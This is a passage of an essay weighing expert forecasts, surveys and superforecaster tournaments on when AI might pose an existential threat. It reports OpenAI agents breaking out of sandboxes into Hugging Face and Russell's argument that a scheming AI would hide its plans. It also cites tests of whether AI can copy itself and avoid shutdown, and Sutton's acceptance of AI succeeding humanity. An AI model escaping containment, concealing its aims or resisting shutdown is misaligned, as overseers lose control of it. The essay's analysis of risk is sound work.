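The comparison to Mars also makes waiting look safer than it may be, because a population grows over generations and settlers can track its growth and change course once the colony feels crowded. The comparison doesn't suit every danger from AI either. Blumenthal and colleagues present it alongside an open letter in which 116 technology leaders urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Such weapons don't need general intelligence, so even a correct forecast that AGI was centuries away would not have justified delaying a ban.

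Russell's remarks to NDTV in September 2026 bear on whether there will be plenty of time, although he was not answering Ng. He wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they may release it, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. Safeguards would then have to be ready before the dangerous system was, which leaves less time than the forecast date suggests. He also doubts that the danger will be visible in advance. Chimpanzees could not explain how humans might make them extinct, because they cannot comprehend nuclear weapons. People may likewise not understand the risk from superintelligence "until it is too late". He also argues that an AI system has no incentive to cause a catastrophe that would lead governments to shut the industry down, and that if it planned a catastrophe, it would choose one that people could not reverse.

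That last argument applies only to a system that plans far ahead and can conceal what it is doing. Systems that are worse at this may be detected first. People noticed and recovered from Russell's own example of lost control, in which OpenAI's systems broke into the AI company Hugging Face. So there has already been some warning, though it helps only if people act on it in time.

Whether it is safe to wait therefore depends less on how distant the danger is than on whether a warning would leave enough time to build safeguards. If safeguards took two years and an unmistakable warning came five years ahead, waiting would do no harm. If they take fifteen years and no clear warning comes, the panel's figure of 2.1% a year implies a 27% chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready if work starts now, and a 41% chance if it starts in ten years. If the safeguards would cut the risk of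 catastrophe from 5% to 1%, the ten-year delay adds a little over half a percentage point to that risk, which is a small increase in the chance of losing everything.

Nobody knows how long the safeguards will take. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, according to NDTV Profit. Hassabis, who is more hopeful, told the King's reception in December that "we need to give ourselves the time and space to get the science right", as LBC reports. Political agreement also takes time. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for urgent international guardrails on 30 November 2026, but was aiming for an agreement at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI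 tipping point* (2026). He told Parliament that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

The downsides of acting early depend on the action. The American government's counterpart to the institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. Even a risk well below 1% would justify spending on that scale. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposed measures including independent checks on developers and quick reporting of incidents, which would also give people more warning. Halting the development of advanced AI would have far greater downsides, because it would delay new medicines and other benefits, so only a higher or nearer risk would justify it.

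Early work can also be wasted. In 2015 a researcher would have had to design safeguards for machines that nobody knew how to build, so Ng had a point when he called such work unproductive. His argument is weaker now that researchers can test safeguards on capable systems, although methods that work on these systems may fail on later ones.

### Turning the phrase into a forecast

To make a checkable claim, the speaker would have to name the event, a date and a probability, and state what he assumes people will do in the meantime. For example, he might say, "If companies keep roughly their present safeguards, I put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control by the end of 2036 at 1%." Turner's estimate of one in three already includes a date and a condition.

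Even so, a forecast of extinction is hard to test, because nobody would be left to confirm it. Survival would also be weak evidence against it. The speaker thought humanity had a 99% chance of still being here in 2036, and Turner thought it had a 67% chance, so survival until then would favour the speaker's forecast by only about three to two.

A forecast of when the dangerous systems will arrive is easier to test, because people will probably still be alive to check it. If AGI has not arrived by 2036, the result will favour the panel's 19% over the fast forecaster's 75% by more than three to one, and if it has, the result will favour the fast forecaster by nearly four to one. The speaker would also need to say who decides whether a system counts as AGI. The panel leaves that decision to its members.

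He also does not have to wait ten years for evidence. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long each task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert gives even odds that by 2030 a model will succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. A speaker who thinks the danger is distant could give his own date for that milestone and say how much he would shorten his timeline if it came early.

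## What senior scientists have said

Very few senior scientists have said what they expect AI to do to humanity, by when and with what probability. Some give a date for AGI but not for a catastrophe. Others warn of a catastrophe without dating it, and a few think it is a mistake to ask. Geoffrey Hinton gives numbers more readily than most, but the outcome and deadline they refer to vary between interviews.

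### No existential threat

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also has "zero concerns" about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. He thinks they did exactly what people had asked, and he blames the leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off computer environments that should have contained them.

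Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* for the Korean news site iNews24. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that because AI advances gradually in many fields, a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take charge. He also said that current AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. Because that exception is large, he and the Royal Society's mathematicians may disagree more about the consequences of AI's abilities than about the abilities themselves.

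Some of LeCun's remarks are about today's systems, and others are about any system people might build. In September he told students and visitors at Sciences Po in Paris that large language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). Someone could agree and still fear a different kind of AI. LeCun himself runs AMI Labs, where he is developing systems that learn how the physical world behaves instead of predicting the next word. His confidence about the long run must therefore rest mainly on his belief that progress will be gradual and that engineers can make the machines safe. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

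He has not given a probability. Axios quotes him as saying that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is hard to turn into a number because nobody knows the probability of a nuclear holocaust.

Melanie Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan are also close to the no-risk position. Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard human values, and her doubt does not depend on a date. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out his position with Sayash Kapoor in the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They reject the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They give a timescale only for economic change, which they expect AI to bring about over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

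### A distant threat

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a list of dated predictions about technology. He marked some of them "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050, when he would be 95. One of these was for a robot that has any real idea of its own existence, or that understands people as a six-year-old does. He did not expect a robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

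This forecast is much easier to check than the remark attributed to the Royal Society's president, because Brooks named the event and the year. But it is about robots, and a system could be dangerous without understanding people as a child does.

In a 2023 AFP interview published by TRENDS MENA, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, said he was not that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. Three years later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about the scenario Jacob Coxon had just described on television, in which humans might be gone within five years. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he disagreed with Coxon about the timing but found his account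 plausible. It is unclear how much danger Marcus sees after 2030, because he also complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", and that seems to go beyond a disagreement about timing.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away, a sceptical forecast by Silicon Valley's standards. But even Sir Paul Nurse, at 77, might still be alive then. Karpathy's forecast therefore supports doubts about an existential threat within scientists' lifetimes only if a catastrophe would come many years after AGI.

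### A real threat, without a number

Martin Rees worries more about the failure of interconnected systems than about a takeover, but he has given neither a date nor a probability for such a failure. Terence Tao supports the mathematicians' letter to Nurse, which suggests that he takes warnings of extinction seriously, but his support is not a forecast. In an interview with *The Atlantic*, according to Talking Points Memo's summary, his concern was harm to the openness of mathematics.

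Some scientists outside Britain and North America share the concern. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Bengio and Stuart Russell in signing a statement drafted at a meeting in Venice. It warned that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Like the one-sentence statement of 2023, it included no probability.

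Demis Hassabis expects AGI within a few years but gives no date for a disaster. In February 2025 he said it "seems insane" to think there is nothing to worry about when the technology is so powerful and nobody fully understands it. The quotation comes from a list of dated remarks compiled by ControlAI, a campaign group. The list covers many people over many years, but its compilers looked for alarming remarks and cut most of them to a sentence or two, so it is not a reliable guide to how common alarm is among scientists.

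In September 2025, Stuart Russell called it "completely unacceptable" to proceed towards superintelligence with no concrete plan to control it. A year earlier, he had said that the companies think there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction at some point, but he did not say whether he agreed. Whether he did would make little difference to his demand that developers demonstrate safety first.

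Bengio said in June 2025 that on the current path "we are basically playing Russian roulette with humanity". He was surely using a figure of speech, not estimating the risk at one in six, or about 17%. In May 2025 he said it was very plausible that machines would "one day" be smarter than people, which leaves the date open. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who signed a letter in October 2026 calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. A scientist could sign that letter because of what happened to Hugging Face, without having any opinion about extinction.

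### Hinton's estimates

The figure that people usually quote from Hinton is a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Over the past few years he has given or endorsed several others:

- **June 2024.** He said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. The remark is on ControlAI's list.
- **July 2025.** He put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).
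- **June 2026.** Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, gave his estimate as a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years.
- **September 2026.** He told the BBC that an estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which was Evan Hubinger's, was not unreasonable.
- **October 2026.** Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said that all Hinton's predictions were wrong and that the 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk.
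- **November 2026.** He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, and gave no number.

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. Catastrophic harm includes disasters that people survive, and calling Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" is weaker than adopting it. The estimates also cover different periods. If the risk is the same every year, 10–20% over thirty years comes to about 3.5–7% in the first ten, while 10% in ten years comes to about 27% over thirty. The September remark was therefore much more alarming than the June estimate.

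The June 2024 remark implies that Hinton had lowered his public figure out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Averaging that figure with those colleagues' own estimates therefore counts their opinions twice.

Lichtenberg also reports that Hinton, who was then 78, a year older than Nurse, expects AI to surpass human intelligence within his own lifetime. He therefore holds almost the opposite of the "not in my lifetime" view on the arrival of dangerous systems, though not necessarily on extinction.

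He told *The Guardian* in the autumn of 2026 that an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl would happen at the end of that year or in 2027, according to *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Mediafax's Romanian report on the interview. His examples were an attack on electricity generation that causes a massive blackout and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. He thinks people could recover from either, so neither would be existential, and he hopes the shock would get their attention. He also denied being a pessimist and said that AI could bring a wonderful future.

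### A near threat

Most of the people who put a large probability on extinction within about ten years, including Hubinger, Coxon and Alex Turner, work for AI companies or used to. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes Coxon, who is 27, as a junior researcher. Marcus disagrees with Coxon's forecast but defends his standing, pointing out that Coxon worked in a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years. Among senior academics, Hinton comes closest to the group's view.

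Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the figure at 99.99%, higher than any of them, though Axios does not give a deadline for it. ControlAI lists a September 2025 remark in which he said that humanity was engineering its own extinction "unless we impose hard limits, now" on AI that improves itself.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has estimated both when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause human extinction, though at different times. In January 2025 he stood by an old prediction that gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. When asked in 2011 how likely AI was to cause human extinction, he replied that he didn't know the probability of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Multiplying the two estimates gives a risk of between 2.5% and 25% by about 2029. The wide range probably reflects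 how little he thought anyone knew, and he may have changed his mind about the extinction risk since 2011.

### The positions side by side

The table lists scientists roughly from least to most alarmed. Emily Bender and Richard Sutton come last because they do not fit in that order.

| Person | Field | What they expect, and by when | Probability or date? | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Computer science | No AI takeover; gradual progress | Neither | October 2026 |
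| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | A superintelligent system would not disregard human values | Neither | 2024 |
| Arvind Narayanan | Computer science | Economic transformation over decades | Rough date, for economic change | April 2025 |
| Rodney Brooks | Robotics | No robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050 | Date, for capability | January 2018 |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | Deaths caused by AI, but not extinction by 2030 | Date | September and October 2026 |
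| Andrej Karpathy | Computer science | AGI in about a decade | Date, for AGI | October 2025 |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | Breakdown of interconnected systems, more than a takeover | Neither | 2023 |
| Terence Tao | Mathematics | Harm to the openness of mathematics; supports the "emergency" letter | Neither | 2026 |
| Andrew Yao | Computer science | Possible catastrophe from loss of control or misuse | Neither | September 2024 |
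| Demis Hassabis | AI and neuroscience | AGI within a few years; keeping it safe is very hard | Date, for AGI | May 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science | People may not understand the risk until it is too late | Neither | September 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer science | Machines smarter than people "one day", perhaps with hostile goals | Neither | May 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer science | 10–20% chance of extinction in the coming decades | Probability and rough date | October 2026 |
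| Shane Legg | Computer science | Even chance of AGI by 2028 | Both, for AGI | January 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger | AI safety | More than 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Both | September 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science | Near-certain catastrophe | Probability | Undated; reported September 2026 |
| Emily Bender | Linguistics | Rejects the way the debate is framed | Neither | 2026 |
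| Richard Sutton | Computer science | AI will succeed humanity, and people should not fear it | Neither | September 2023 |

Only Hinton and Hubinger give both a probability of extinction and a date by which it could happen. None of the unworried scientists gives a probability, so LeCun's could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Mitchell's and Rees's statements deserve less weight than the recent ones because they came before most of the progress that alarmed the mathematicians.

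### Scientists who changed their minds

Until 2023, Hinton himself thought the danger was distant. That May, he said he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. He was 75, so by his old estimate he would have been at least 105 when it arrived, and he could reasonably have said "not in my lifetime". In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and began explaining the change with a large language model at Google, where he then worked.

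In interviews that spring he also gave a more general reason. He had spent decades trying to make computers learn as brains do, assuming that the brain's way was better, but had come to suspect that the machines' way might be superior. Thousands of copies of one digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost at once, whereas people have to pass on what they know slowly, in words.

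Bengio changed his view in the same year. He told a United States Senate hearing in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades because progress had been unexpectedly fast. LeCun, the third winner of their award, saw the same progress and did not change his view, so the evidence of 2023 evidently did not settle the matter among people who knew it equally well.

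More recent changes have been smaller. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in March 2023 that extreme caution about AI struck him as "far from absurd". By May 2025 he was "fully convinced" that governments needed to be more cautious, because of the "civilization-changing enormity" of what people were creating. Both remarks are on ControlAI's list. The second comes from his endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which he suggested that a reader could agree with only a quarter of the book and still reach the same conclusion.

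The Royal Society's mathematicians are the clearest case from 2026. They came to take other people's warnings seriously because of AI models' progress in mathematics. Few of them have published their own forecasts.

Marcus has become more pessimistic about the harm AI will do, but he has not changed his mind about extinction. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus now predicts AI will cause deaths.

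All these changes are towards greater concern. That is some evidence that the case for concern has grown stronger, but scientists who become less worried have less reason to announce it, and reporters have less reason to cover it.

### Disagreements about more than the level of risk

Gary Marcus is among those least worried about extinction, but he supports regulating AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he called for a national or international AI agency. On 29 September 2026, the day President Trump met the heads of the big technology companies, he argued on PBS News that self-regulation was not enough (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). His reasons are the harms that AI already causes and those he expects soon, none of which depends on superintelligence.

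Marcus blames the people who warn of imminent AGI for making regulation harder. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that they oversold generative AI and so made the companies that produce it far more powerful than they deserve to be. He agrees with them about preparing for the future, but wants to start from "a realistic assessment of the present". LeCun shares his low opinion of talk about the end of the world but, unlike Marcus, opposes calls to slow development.

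People with similar estimates can disagree about policy too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10–25%. That is close to Hinton's range but covers more kinds of disaster. Hinton told Kennedy that he was glad Anthropic warned people, but he would rather slow everything down and was not convinced by its argument for continuing to develop AI in case China got there first.

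Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, expects roughly the event that Hinton fears but does not regard it as a catastrophe. He said in September 2023 that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". ControlAI still includes him in its list, where a quick reader could mistake him for another worried scientist.

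Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the debate itself. Prospect quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The article argues that enthusiasts and alarmists in the industry both describe their technology as immensely powerful and that interviewers believe them, while critics get little attention except as designated sceptics. On this view, the companies benefit whenever people argue about whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because both sides assume the companies are building something close to godlike.

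The objection is fair when applied to the coverage of September 2026, when Coxon's posts received far more attention than the reasons behind them. It does not settle whether the danger is real, because an industry can profit from a true warning. Nor does it put Bender in agreement with people who say "not in my lifetime", because they are giving a comforting answer to a question she rejects.

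## What surveys and forecasters say, and whether their numbers can be trusted

The opinions of well-known scientists show how widely experts disagree, but surveys are needed to estimate how many researchers hold each view. In the latest large survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 10% and expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042. Both figures depend heavily on how the questions were worded, and nobody knows what the large majority who did not respond would have said.

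### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the third survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. It offered payment and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

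AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways and gave each respondent one version at random. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another version added a deadline of 100 years and also produced a median of 5%. The third asked only about cases in which people's inability to control AI caused the outcome, and its median was 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome and so cannot be likelier than all of them combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but mentioning a specific cause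 evidently made the outcome seem more likely.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, describes the survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%.

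The median had therefore doubled in a year, but a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds, because people tend to give round numbers. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had given a slightly lower answer, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose by only two percentage points.

Neither average reflects a consensus. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents to the fourth survey said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

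It is also unclear how literally the respondents meant their answers. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, but only 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The general question about extinction has no deadline, so a respondent could consistently believe in a 10% risk and still worry more about deepfakes if she thought most of that risk lay beyond the next thirty years. That view would be close to the distant-risk position. But some respondents may have entered a fairly low number without thinking about what it implied.

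### When machines will match people

Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which the AI Impacts wiki defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for an even chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

Other respondents estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and in the fourth survey they were still 56 years apart, 2042 and 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Someone who is 20 in 2026 would be 36 at the earlier of the latest two dates and 92 at the later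 one. Depending on which question they quote, journalists could report that AI researchers expect such machines to exist for most of that person's working life or only near the end of their life.

Definitions matter just as much in the newest survey, which the publication Cybernews conducted with 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose experts gave 2050, used a far more demanding definition. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the margin of error on the 22.3% would be about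 eight points either way because the sample is so small. In the same survey, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual. This finding has almost no bearing on extinction, because the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

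### Who answers, and a worked case

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that the sample or the questions exaggerate fear of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the extinction question promotes the idea it is supposed to measure. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents to the 2023 survey answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

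A sample of volunteers can give very different estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but the organisers had also changed the wording, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

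AI Impacts has done much better than that. In 2023, about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so sceptics did not quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people who were already very worried about AI. It also means that many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question, which makes them less credible as expert forecasts.

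These checks concern the 2023 survey. The response rate fell by a third in the next survey, and the people who didn't respond may have been different.

A few high answers can raise a survey's mean without changing its median. Suppose ten researchers answer a survey with the probabilities 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 45 and 70%. Their answers have a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%, like those of the real respondents in 2024. The two highest answers account for almost two-thirds of the mean. If the highest were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 21% and the median would stay at 10%.

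Now suppose that researchers who would answer below 10% are only half as likely to reply as the others. Then for each of the four low answers, the survey missed another. Adding these gives fourteen people, with a median of 5% and a mean of 13.5%. If everyone has also divided their probability equally between extinction and permanent disempowerment, the numbers for extinction alone are half as large.

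| What the figure covers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The ten who replied | 10% | 18.2% |
| With the missing low answers added | 5% | 13.5% |
| The same fourteen people, extinction only | 2.5% | 6.8% |

A headline could therefore accurately report 18% or 2.5% without anyone having changed their mind. The bias could also run the other way. If worried researchers were more reluctant to respond, the true median would be 12.5% and the mean about 22%. AI Impacts found a hint of this in 2023. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. Women were also less likely to respond, but they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

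No one knows the true split between extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts lists this among its survey's main weaknesses and says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

The format of the answer may matter even more. Karger and colleagues (2023) gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their estimates as "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities came out nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That reply is partly persuasive, but estimates that can shrink so much when the format changes hardly reflect a belief in a particular number.

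### Why experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or 10%. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also contacted doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or only about ten people, worked in AI safety.

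The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and tended to expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

Field asked respondents whether they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," which is close to what many people take "not in my lifetime" to mean. By AGI he meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 42% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be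 concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that do not require AGI, such as a terrorist's use of a weaker system, or they may want specialists to work on a danger that everyone else can ignore for now.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) and 63% for instrumental convergence, the thesis behind much of the fear about machines' aims. (According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.) The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

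Field concludes that better explanation of these concepts would help. It might, but the correlation does not show that ignorance causes complacency. People who worry about AI have more reason to read the literature, and those who read it and find it unconvincing have little reason to read more. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of machine learning itself, with about four in ten unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard if specialised topic. And a few of the best-informed people in the debate, such as Yann LeCun and David Thorstad, reject the arguments for existential risk.

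### Superforecasters against specialists

Superforecasters, who unlike most AI researchers have a record of scored predictions, have given much lower estimates of the risk of extinction than those researchers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting existential and catastrophic risks, according to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy, which gave both groups good reason to explain their forecasts.

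By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The AI Impacts question is much broader because it includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, so the specialists' 3% and the researchers' 5% may well reflect the same opinion.

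After months of argument, an eightfold gap remained between the two groups. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have occurred. Human extinction never has, and predictions of doom have failed many times. They also tend to notice how many separate things must go wrong before the last few thousand people die. Specialists start from the technology and ask what could stop a system that outthinks everyone, and they consider the past a poor guide to a machine without precedent. Selection probably explains some of the difference too, because people who already fear extinction are more likely to become experts on it, and the organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk.

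The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical (Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Together, the participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, and neither side moved much towards the other.

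The two groups agreed far more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics mostly thought the harm would come much later than the worried group feared, or would fall short of an existential catastrophe in this century.

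Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction must rest mainly on what they expect after AGI exists, because they do not expect it to arrive late. Both groups in the 2023 exercise thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. Their forecasts therefore give little support to scientists who are calm because they think AGI is a century away.

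### Should anyone use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all such probabilities. They accept that policymakers may have to act before there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, because by then it could be too late. But they argue that governments must also set priorities, and that governments don't spend much time on the risk of an alien invasion, for example.

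They argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of cases for the arrival of superhuman machines. Extinction looks very unlikely if we compare their arrival with that of earlier technologies, but quite likely if we compare it with what happened to other species when humans arrived. There is no adequate theory either. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand how it moves, but nobody has equations for how a society and its AI systems will behave.

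That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue cannot be scored. Superforecasters earn the title on questions that resolve within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to a unique event decades away. Even survival until 2100 would only slightly favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the specialists' 3%, because the two estimates imply survival chances of about 99.6% and 97%.

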